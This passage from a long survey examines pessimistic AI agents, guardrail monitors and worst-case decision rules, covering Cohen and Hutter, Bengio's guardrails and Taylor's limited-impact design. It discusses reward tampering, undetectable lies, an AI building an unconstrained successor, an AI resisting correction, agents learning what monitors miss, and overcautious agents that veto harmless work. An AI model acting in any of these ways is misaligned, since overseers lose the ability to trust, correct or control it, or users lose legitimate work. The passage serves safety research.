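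Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could give the true environment a large weight w(μ) before the agent starts to act. This would not change c_E, because nothing that happens before E can change the ratio. The designers can't calculate c_E either. To count the bits, they would have to write a formal definition of the catastrophe, which the method is meant to spare them. They could guess a generous upper limit, but a β high enough for that limit would also admit a doomsday model for every harmless novelty of similar complexity, making the agent as reluctant to try a new medicine as to release a new virus.

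Cohen and Hutter's informal argument that the agent would be useful assumes a much lower β. They argue that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people by acting on every pattern that the evidence makes more than 99% likely to be real. They suspect that people very often overlook such patterns.

Cohen and Hutter also expect a moderate β to prevent wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. Suppose operators type in the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent could explain its rewards by how satisfied the operators are, or by which keys someone presses. A Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to test which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations expects little reward from seizing it, because that would leave the operators dissatisfied. β needn't be extreme for the agent to consider both, since both could have substantial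 weight. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this reassurance is informal, and they advise taking the worry about wireheading more seriously than the reassurance.

The two arguments therefore support different agents. At 99%, the agent may well be useful, but the theorem gives no protection against a catastrophe to which the agent's models assign a probability of one in a billion. The protection is strong at the level the theorem requires, but the agent may then do little that its mentor hasn't done. Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety.

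Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this his main objection in a comment on the post. He agreed with the aim, since an AI that never does anything drastic in a new situation would avoid most of what people fear. He also liked that the agent uses its own uncertainty to decide when to defer, while other designs use a separate detector for unusual situations. But he doubted that any method without information about human values could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He had the same doubt about impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing its surroundings too much. He still thought pessimism was a valuable idea if designers didn't push it to the extreme.

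Some earlier evidence supports this. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett (2003), who found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent is less extreme because it ignores the least likely models, but it becomes more like Gaskett's as β approaches 1.

### A trained adversary

No computer can run Cohen and Hutter's agent with a realistic set of world-models. The agent would have to weigh an enormous number of programs against the entire history and then plan against all the plausible ones. Cohen's first idea for a practical version was an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan look bad.

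His later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* turns this into a training method. The agent collects data by acting in the real world. The adversary is a world-model that learns from these data. It is also trained to predict low rewards for the agent, but it must explain the data almost as well as the best model available. The agent then learns to do well inside this world-model. Letting the adversary fall further short of the best model makes the agent more pessimistic, so this leeway plays the same role as β.

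Cohen uses the method to sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system won't cause a particular harm. His first example is lying. Designers provide training data in which every lie received the lowest reward. These data fit a world-model in which any lie gets the lowest reward, but they also fit one in which only lies that people can detect do. An agent that plans with the most likely model might learn to tell undetectable lies. The adversary picks the harsher model because it leaves the agent with less reward. Inside that model, the agent can try out subtle lies that no human has faced, and it gets the lowest reward for them too. AI systems often behave badly in situations unlike their training, and Cohen sees this as an answer to that problem because the agent has already practised the new actions in the adversary's world.

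He makes the same argument about tampering with feedback. Even if the most likely model implies that an agent can escape punishment by tampering successfully, the adversary can choose a model in which all tampering leads to punishment.

The argument is appealing but depends on very clean data. Cohen says that designers can easily provide data in which lying was always punished, but a person who rewards a lie by mistake adds evidence against the harsher model. If that model gives a lie a 1% chance of going unpunished, each lie the designers miss worsens its fit by about 6.6 bits, and a thousand missed lies worsen it by about 6,600 bits. The adversary needs at least that much leeway to keep using the harsher model, and that much leeway would also let it use many absurd models. The safety case also assumes that the adversary's training finds the harsher model. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers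 every plausible model, but an adversary can use only those its search finds.

Cohen applies the same idea to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. In their example, an AI guards a diamond, and its developers want to learn what it knows about whether the diamond is still there. They train a reporter, a model that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions, on videos that people have labelled. The reporter may learn to translate what the AI knows, or it may learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Either reporter would fit the labels, and their answers would differ only when a thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it in place.

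Cohen proposes training several different reporters that fit the labels and raising the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing, which works as long as one of them is a true translator. Developers could also train a single reporter with a small penalty for answering that the diamond is safe, so that it reports a theft whenever plausible reporters would disagree. He adds that many proposed solutions to the problem make misleading reporters more complex without ruling them out, which would reduce the number of reporters or the size of the penalty needed.

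Fewer reporters would be an advantage because they would raise fewer false alarms. If each reporter wrongly reported a theft on 1% of days, independently of the others, 100 reporters would raise at least one false alarm on about 63% of days. A guard who gets that many may start to ignore alarms.

### When no action looks acceptable

An adversary with enough leeway can invent a plausible account of how any action ends badly, and then the agent can't act at all. *Safety cases for Pessimism* accepts this and offers several replies.

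Cohen's first reply is to add training data in which ordinary actions turned out well. The adversary has to fit these data, so it can't predict disaster from every action. Cohen and Hutter's theorem on performance also implies that an agent with a mentor eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This reply is convincing for routine work. But data about familiar actions can't show that a truly new one is safe, and a highly capable AI would be most valuable for its new actions.

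Another reply is to make the agent pessimistic about selected questions only. A developer with examples of truths and lies could make an agent pessimistic about whether it is lying, and leave it neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The developer could also penalize complex world-models, so that the ferry theory is too complicated for the adversary to use. Selective pessimism is probably the most practical of these suggestions, but someone has to choose the questions, so the method no longer serves its original purpose of protecting the agent against dangers that nobody thought of.

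Finally, Cohen argues that an agent too pessimistic to be useful would fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. That is right for an agent that can stop safely, but one that stops halfway through landing a plane could cause a crash. The argument also assumes that developers will accept a useless agent. They are more likely to give the adversary less leeway until the agent becomes productive, and would have no way of knowing when they had gone too far.

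### Attempts since 2025

The most direct successor, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the minimum over world-models. Its agent has a precise prior and maximizes expected value, but it believes that rewards, which actually lie between 0 and 1, could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. An agent used to rewards near the top of this range has little to gain from a novel scheme and a lot to lose. If the expected value of its best policy falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until that value recovers.

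If the agent assigns probability p to rewards of −L starting now and continuing forever, the value of its best policy is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a p of 0.2% is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor, and with L = 999,999, a p of two in a million is enough.

This supports the Bayesian reply that a low enough utility for disaster can produce caution without a new decision rule. But the agent must give disaster some probability. Ebtekar and Cohen ensure this with AIXI's simplicity prior, which includes models in which disaster follows any simple event that hasn't happened before.

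Ebtekar and Cohen criticize the 2020 agent for being more complicated and for having no guarantee about how fast it learns. Theirs can have several mentors. The number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than the best of them grows only a little faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps, so such steps become an ever smaller share of the total. The safety result is also tighter. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a fixed constant, the agent never triggers E before a mentor does as long as

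L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

The complexity of the true environment no longer matters. A higher L makes the agent wait for more than one precedent. If L is 1,000 times as large as this condition requires, E must have happened at least 36 times before the agent will trigger it itself.

The designers now face the same dilemma with L that they faced with β. They still don't know K(E), and each extra bit of K(E) doubles the L they need. Ebtekar and Cohen prove an upper limit on the expected number of steps the agent hands over for safety reasons, and this limit also doubles with each bit. They concede that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't pursue a good outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has. More adventurous mentors might help if someone could formally verify that they were safe.

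They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. Building one would be an unprecedented action, so a large enough L should prevent it, but only if a sufficiently short program can recognize a successor.

The new agent can't run on a computer either. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen still listed computable approximations as future work and wrote that experiments would have to show whether any value of L is both safe and practical. They hope existing machine-learning techniques can be adapted, because there is some evidence that neural networks approximate the ideal form of prediction their agent uses.

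Something like Cohen's adversary already works in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. Such an agent can plan actions that succeed only because its world-model is wrong. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy to maximize its reward while a world-model adapts to minimize it, within limits. The method outperformed a range of leading offline methods on 12 noisy simulated control tasks and three tasks based on tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor. This is good evidence that an adversarial world-model can make a small controller more robust to disturbances, but lying, tampering and unprecedented catastrophes are much harder tests.

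The training can also be unstable. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) examines an adversary that lowers the policy's value while staying close to the recorded data. At some settings, the estimated value of actions diverged.

Other researchers try to do without the mentor, since a capable one may be expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that can abstain from acting when an input looks unfamiliar. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on others, and some of its mistakes may be irreparable. Plaut proves that an agent that always begins by exploring, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret in the worst case. Abstaining protects the agent from this, provided that doing nothing is safe.

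## Can a separate monitor block actions that any plausible theory calls harmful?

Cohen and Hutter's method requires the agent itself to be pessimistic, so it doesn't protect against agents built differently. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) puts the caution in a separate monitor, called a guardrail, which takes no actions of its own. When another AI proposes an action, the guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and vetoes the action if the bound is above a threshold.

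The idea goes back to *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 essay in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that humanity can't risk building a superintelligent AI that is confidently wrong about harm. The 2024 paper by Bengio and his co-authors illustrates the problem with a committee of experts. One expert has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that expert. If the committee always accepts the most alarming estimate, it never underestimates the danger, but its least sensible member may make every decision. The paper's method therefore takes into account how plausible each theory is.

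### The cautious bound

Each theory gives probabilities for what the monitor will observe and for the harm that an action would cause. The monitor starts with a precise prior over theories and updates it by Bayes' rule, which gives every theory a current weight. For each proposed action, it finds the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm:

τ̃ = argmax over τ of P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ, data)

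It then uses the harm probability of τ̃, without the weight, as its bound. Suppose there are two theories.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |

The products add up to the average probability of harm, about 0.016. Theory 2 has the larger product, so the cautious bound is 0.3. If the threshold is 0.05, the averaging monitor permits the action and the cautious monitor vetoes it. The cautious monitor keeps vetoing until evidence lowers theory 2's weight below about 0.3%, whereas the averaging monitor would veto only if that weight rose above about 16%. The rule still excludes far-fetched theories, because a theory with a weight of one in a million has a product of at most 0.000001, even if it predicts certain harm.

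In other cases the rule is less cautious than averaging. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.04, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.3. The products are 0.036 and 0.03. The first is larger, so the bound is the first theory's harm probability, 0.04, which is below the threshold, while the average of 0.066 is above it.

### When the bound holds

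Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound eventually holds if the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the true theory belongs to a countable set of distinct theories, and the prior gives it a probability above zero. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the true theory eventually has the largest weight and keeps it. If the rule then picks a different theory, that theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because it has less weight but its weight multiplied by its predicted harm is no smaller.

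The theorem gives no way to tell whether this point has passed. As the weight of the true theory approaches 1, the average probability of harm approaches the true value, so by the time the guarantee applies, the monitor may have little uncertainty left to guard against.

If the prior gives the true theory no probability, the monitor may never settle on one theory. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin and a monitor that considers only two biased ones. Suppose the biased coins land heads 70% and 30% of the time. When heads are ahead by ten, the 70% theory is about 4,800 times as probable as the 30% theory, and when tails are ahead by ten, the reverse is true. Heads and tails each keep retaking the lead, and their largest leads keep growing, so the monitor alternates forever between being nearly certain of one false theory and nearly certain of the other. If an action did harm whenever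 the coin landed heads, the monitor's bound on the probability of harm would sometimes be 30% when the true probability was 50%.

### Data shaped by the agent's own actions

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are usually not independent. To handle such data, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against a true theory. For any δ between 0 and 1, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, a true theory that starts at 10% has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.5%.

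The monitor can therefore consider every theory that still has a reasonable weight. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. These theories form a credal set, and the bound is the highest harm probability that any of them gives. In the example with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, theory 2 stays in the set as long as α is at most 0.05.

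With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at every step and for every action, provided that

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

The theories no longer have to be distinct, but to choose α, the designers need to know roughly how small the prior weight could be, not just that it is above zero. As with β for the pessimistic agent, a simplicity prior could require an α so extreme that many far-fetched theories could block an action.

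A small α helps against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α both are likely to stay in the credal set. If the first theory also counts falsifying the records as harm, the monitor can veto the initial attempt to falsify them. But if an attempt succeeds, the false records become evidence for the second theory, and the first theory may drop out of the set.

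### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a list of ten 0s and 1s that the agent can see, and the bandit has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists counts as a theory, and all have equal prior probability.

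The bandit explodes if a reward is above a limit, which Bengio and colleagues set at the average reward of a typical best arm. An arm with exactly that average explodes on half its pulls. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so it tends to choose dangerous ones. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the bandit explodes or the monitor vetoes every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each monitor at several values of the veto threshold C.

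| Probability that the monitor compares with C | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability of an explosion | Almost no explosions when C is small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over all theories | No explosions when C is small, but many when it is larger; usually less reward than with the true probability |
| Harm probability of the theory with the largest product | Few explosions and little reward |
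| Highest in the credal set, with α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because the monitor vetoes almost every arm |
| Highest in the credal set, with α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because the monitor considers few theories and rarely vetoes an arm |

With α in the middle of its range, the credal-set monitor performed much like the averaging one. At some settings it had more explosions and less reward, and at others the opposite.

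A threshold of 0.1 wasn't safe even with perfect knowledge of each arm. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is about 93%. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.0004.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which falls to zero when α reaches about 0.001. For larger values of α, the actual frequency was much higher than the guarantee. But for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the bound was usually too low when α was large, and the high overall frequency came from safer arms.

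The experiment therefore doesn't show that either cautious rule is better than averaging. The test also favours averaging, because the simulation chose each hidden list with exactly the probability the prior gave it. In the trap bandit of Aryal and colleagues, caution helped when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, and the exploding bandit doesn't include such a case.

### What a working monitor would need

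The designers need data that contain information about harm, but they don't have to define it formally. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. They suggest describing harm in ordinary language and letting the monitor divide its probability among possible interpretations of the description. An interpretation under which the action is harmful would then contribute to the bound.

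A monitor can calculate exact weights for 1,024 theories but not for realistic theories of the world. A neural network would have to estimate those weights, and the monitor would have to search for a cautious theory each time the agent proposed an action. Finding the credal set is much harder than estimating the weights. The estimation and the search both introduce errors, and an agent that proposes many actions may learn which kinds of harm the monitor misses.

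The monitor may also veto harmless actions, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from such actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could refute these theories by demonstrating harmless behaviour, but like Cohen's extra training data, this would help mainly with familiar actions.

A veto can also cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch, which might repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 10% with the patch, and 40% without it because attackers already know about the vulnerability. A monitor with a threshold of 5% vetoes the patch and leaves the larger risk in place. The 2024 rule can't avoid this because it accounts only for harm that might follow the proposed action.

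### Scientist AI

Bengio has since made the monitor part of a larger programme called Scientist AI, which aims to build an AI that understands and predicts the world but has no goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a system to reject another AI's actions when the probability of harm is too high. Under the proposal, the monitor can also refuse to answer questions about nearly impossible situations, especially if harm could result, because estimates that depend on such situations are unreliable.

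*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design so far. The predictor learns from text that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write without adopting their goals. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Separate code proposes actions and uses the predictor as a guardrail.

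This guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it abstains. It blocks the action if acting raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It would allow the patch, because going from 40% to 10% lowers the log-odds. But a limit on log-odds can block a tiny increase in risk and allow a large one. If the limit is a rise of 1, the guardrail blocks an action that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to five in a million (a rise of 1.6), but allows one that raises it from 40% to 60% (a rise of 0.8). Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes abstaining is the conservative option, and that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is risky.

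The 2026 guardrail also relies on the predictor's single estimate, which approximates the average over theories, instead of searching for a cautious theory. Its caution comes from a low limit, which can be enough. In the example with an average of 0.016, if the probability of harm from abstaining is 0.001, the log-odds of harm rise by 2.8 and the guardrail blocks the action. But if a bad prior makes the average badly wrong, the guardrail has no second theory to fall back on.

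The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds a different risk, that training might produce a predictor whose errors add up to serious harm, as if it had a hidden goal. The probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot does severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

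They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single blind spot about vulnerable users could produce thousands of those errors together, so the real share may be far larger. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data, the kind a credal set is meant to guard against.

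Bengio has said the monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all. One possible answer is that judging a plan is a different task from inventing one. Even so, a monitor that must foresee the effects of any plan a superhuman agent might invent would be very hard to build.

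LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, wants to start with a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. It has secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for research staff and computing power, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) still described the experiments to test the paper's assumptions as proposals.

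## When does worst-case reasoning recommend drastic action?

In the software patch example, a monitor with a fixed threshold left the larger risk in place. An agent that follows the worst-case rule can avoid that mistake because it compares acting with waiting. But it can also choose extreme measures, because it picks the option whose worst case is best, and that option may not be the mildest.

Suppose an AI agent runs a regional power grid and sees signs of a possible attack. If it does nothing, the probability of a disaster with a value of −100 is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.4. It can prevent the disaster by cutting off the whole region's power, which has a guaranteed value of −30.

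| Option | Expected value at 0.001 | Expected value at 0.05 | Expected value at 0.4 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.1 | −5 | −40 | −40 |
| Cut the power | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |

The worst-case agent cuts the power because a blackout loses 30, while doing nothing has a worst-case expected loss of 40. A Bayesian with a precise credence of 0.05 does nothing and expects to lose 5. Cutting the power is better by 10 on average if the true probability is 0.4, but worse by 25 if it is 0.05. These unnecessary losses add up when alarms are common. With 20 alarms a year, each with a true probability of 5%, the worst-case agent would lose 600 to blackouts to prevent an expected loss of 100 from disasters.

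Only the upper end of the range affects this choice. The agent cuts the power whenever it is above 0.3, even if the lower end is close to zero. Anyone who can raise the upper end, such as a mugger with a threat, can therefore make the agent cause a blackout. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both options here, so if the default is to leave the power on, only the worst-case agent causes a blackout.

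A milder aversion to ambiguity may also keep an agent from cutting the power. With a best guess of 0.05, an agent that uses Ellsberg's weighted average leaves the power on if that guess gets more than about 29% of the weight. Another rule, α-maximin, takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected values. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, calls it the most popular model of its type. Under this rule, the agent cuts the power only if the lowest value gets more than about 75% of the weight.

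### Where the ambiguity has to lie

Now suppose the agent knows that the probability of a disaster is exactly 0.4 if it does nothing. But nobody has ever cut power to the whole region, and doing so might cause an equally bad disaster, with a probability anywhere from 0.001 to 0.4. Doing nothing is worth −40, and cutting the power is worth between −30.1 and −70. The worst-case agent now leaves the power on. A Bayesian who puts the chance of the new disaster at 0.05 values cutting the power at −35 and does so, which means both agents reverse their earlier choices.

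In general, let c be the cost of intervening and D the cost of a disaster. Let p₀ be the highest probability of disaster that the agent finds plausible if it does nothing, and p₁ the highest if it intervenes. The worst-case agent intervenes when

p₀ − p₁ > c / D

In the first example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.3. In the second, the left side is 0. Ambiguity aversion therefore makes an agent cautious only when the ambiguity is about novel actions and the agent treats the default as well understood.

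The designs that looked safest earlier meet this condition. In the trap bandit, the agent knew that the worse arm held no trap. Cohen and Hutter's agent can defer to a mentor, which matters because past data can't rule out a disaster that will happen unless the agent does something new by a certain date. An agent that considered only this danger would have a reason to try something new. With a high enough β, Cohen and Hutter's agent rates the new action just as badly as not acting differently, so it defers to the mentor when the date arrives.

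The same reversal occurs in a simple model of charitable spending. An altruist can either fund near-term projects worth 1 or try to prevent an existential catastrophe (one that would destroy humanity's long-term potential). Avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100.

| What the altruist knows | What is ambiguous | Value of near-term projects | Value of prevention | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
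| Prevention would work | Whether it is needed | 1 if needed, 101 if not | 100 either way | Prevention |
| Prevention is needed | Whether it would work | 1 either way | 100 if it works, 0 if not | Near-term projects |

The altruist would choose prevention in both cases if they had a precise credence of 50% in the unknown fact. Real altruists are rarely sure either that prevention is needed or that it would work. If both are ambiguous, the worst case is that prevention is needed and fails, so the altruist would choose near-term projects, which score 1 to prevention's 0. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that ambiguity aversion has no fixed tendency to favour or oppose large efforts to prevent catastrophe.

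### Measuring harm from a baseline

The agent in the first grid example judged each outcome as a whole. If it judged only the difference its action makes, it would leave the power on under the worst-case rule, even with the same credal set and payoffs. Compared with doing nothing, cutting the power is worth 100p − 30, where p is the probability of disaster, so its value lies between −29.9 and 10. Doing nothing is always worth 0, which is better than the worst case of −29.9.

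In 2015, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor used a baseline like this in a proposal for an AI with limited impact. Its designers are unsure which utility function is right but know a set V that contains it. They adjust every function in V so that an immediate shutdown has an expected value of 0. The AI then chooses the policy π that maximizes

min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π]

where X is the outcome and O is what the designers have told the AI about the world. This is the worst-case rule, which Taylor calls minimax, applied to ambiguity about values.

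Shutting down always scores 0, so the AI acts only if it expects the action to score at least 0 under every function in V. If the right function is in V, the AI therefore doesn't expect to make things worse than a shutdown would. But this rule may prevent the AI from acting at all. If V contains a function and its exact opposite, any action that raises the score on one lowers it on the other, and the AI may be unable to do anything useful.

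However, the guarantee doesn't limit the size of the AI's effects. An enormous change is acceptable if it isn't a loss under any function in V. If the designers left privacy out of every function, the AI could put everyone under surveillance to gain something they did include. The guarantee also depends on good predictions. Taylor wanted O to contain everything the designers know, because an action may look harmless to an AI that knows less. And the AI has to predict what would happen after a shutdown, including whether people would build a better AI.

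Taylor's design can learn about values without a prior over V. Suppose V has two functions. One outcome is worth 5 under the first function and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 and 5, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. Without further evidence, the AI chooses the compromise. If a later observation will identify the right function 75% of the time, acting on it is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is right, so the AI prefers to wait for the observation. But the more the designers put into O, the less the AI can learn about values from later observations. Taylor saw no clear way to allow learning without weakening the guarantee.

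A more serious problem arises if V contains a mistaken function. People may later notice the mistake and build a new AI that leaves the function out. The original AI still takes that function into account, so it has a reason to stop them or to alter the new AI. Taylor replied that the shutdown baseline already includes people building the new AI. The original therefore can't make the outcome worse, as judged by the new AI's values, than it would have been after a shutdown, provided that those values are in V.

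This limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the original AI has two options. Helping people build the new system adds 5 to the correct function and 0 to the mistaken one, while building the mistaken function into the new system adds 1 to each. The AI chooses the second option because its smallest gain is 1 rather than 0. The correct function's value is still higher than under a shutdown, as the guarantee requires, but people can no longer correct their mistake.

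Taylor also considered adding a small term to make the AI pursue the designers' best guess about values. Taylor thought this could be quite dangerous, because if the AI learned that the guess was wrong, it might try to repair the losses it had caused to other functions instead of shutting down.

Baselines have a more general drawback. *Better difference-making views* objects that a similar form of risk aversion privileges a default option and may favour inaction, because almost any action could backfire. It argues that some of its objections also apply to ambiguity aversion. If the probability of disaster in the grid example were between 0.29 and 0.4, an agent that measured from the default would still leave the power on, because cutting it might do 1 unit more harm than it prevents. A baseline also gives other people a reason to manipulate the default.

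### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar dispute about the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. In its strong form, the principle puts the burden of proof on people who create a potential risk, and it requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form gives no guidance because every option, including inaction, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. In the grid example, it would forbid both cutting the power and leaving it on.

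Sunstein suggests that the precautionary principle seems useful because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and many believe that nature is benign. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and ignore the side effects of regulation.

The worst-case rule avoids this paralysis because it compares how bad the options could be. But the biases Sunstein describes could affect the people who apply it. Designers who tell an agent to treat the default as well understood may have overlooked the default's dangers.

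*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) claims that no version of the principle is a reasonable guide to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. It supports this with two impossibility theorems. The first concerns a version that requires us to prefer whichever option is less likely to be fatal and to be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose option A has a 2% chance of destroying a city and a 1% chance of destroying humanity, while option B has a 1% chance of destroying a city and a 2% chance of destroying humanity. Each has a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so this version ranks them equally. But A is clearly better, because it makes the worse outcome less likely.

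The second theorem concerns a weaker version of the principle, which forbids an option only if it is considerably more likely to be fatal than the alternative and neither chance of death is negligible. This version conflicts with the view that large enough benefits can justify some extra risk. For example, one treatment might cure 90% of patients and kill 2%, while another cures 10% and kills 1%. If the extra percentage point counts as considerable, the principle forbids the first treatment, however much patients want a cure.

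Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes the charge of incoherence, partly on the grounds that Peterson assumes people can always compare the values of different outcomes. They often can't in the cases where they most want to use the principle. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves both results without that assumption. He also lets the agent have a credal set, so it may be unable to say which of two events is more likely.

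For the second result, Stewart needs only one pair of options in which the considerably riskier one is acceptable. This conflicts almost immediately with the principle, which forbids the riskier option in every such pair. A defender could keep the principle by rejecting all such trade-offs, but few people would accept that in medicine. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also finds it difficult to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Peterson allows that the principle may still be useful in other ways, such as deciding who has the burden of proof.

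These theorems don't refute the worst-case rule, because it accepts trade-offs. If the blackout caused a loss of 50 instead of 30, the agent would leave the power on. Stewart discusses a two-step rule that first removes every option that isn't E-admissible and then applies the worst-case rule to the rest. This excludes options like Troffaes's sure bet, but it doesn't prevent the blackout, because cutting the power is best whenever the probability of disaster is above 0.3.

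Stewart contrasts this with a proposal by Paul Bartha and co-authors to avoid catastrophe first and only then maximize expected utility. That order could lead to much more drastic choices. If the grid disaster counts as a catastrophe, an agent would accept a loss of 30 to eliminate even a known 0.1% chance of it, though the expected loss from that chance is only 0.1.

### Why assume the worst?

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes two foundations for these arguments, ambiguity aversion and risk-avoidance. Risk-avoidance gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are precise.

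Buchak models risk-avoidance with a function r that reduces the weight on better outcomes. If an option has a worse outcome worth x and a better one worth y, and the better one has probability p, the option is worth

x + r(p) × (y − x)

In one of her examples, r squares the probability. With this function, the two attitudes lead to opposite choices on the grid:

- If the chance of disaster is known to be 20%, a risk-avoidant agent values doing nothing at −100 + 0.8² × 100 = −36 and cuts the power. The ambiguity-averse agent values it at −20 and leaves the power on.
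- If the chance is between 0.001 and 0.4, the ambiguity-averse agent cuts the power. A risk-avoidant agent with a credence of 0.05 values doing nothing at −9.75 and leaves it on.

Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. The difference also matters in practice to an AI's designers, because better evidence can stop an ambiguity-averse agent from taking drastic action by narrowing its range of probabilities, while a risk-avoidant agent may do so even when it knows the exact probability.

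AI safety researchers often assume the worst for reasons unrelated to either attitude. Buck Shlegeris separates these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. One is that an adversary may be at work. If a misaligned AI is looking for harmful actions that its overseers will miss, it doesn't help much that such actions are rare. Another is that most of the possibilities may be bad. Here it matters how common the bad possibilities are, because training doesn't deliberately select a misaligned AI. If half the AIs it could produce were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

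Other reasons concern where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Researchers who think disaster unlikely may prepare for a world worse than they expect, because their work is most likely to change the outcome when the odds are about even. It may also be worth preventing many individually unlikely failures, since if 100 independent failures each have a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 39%.

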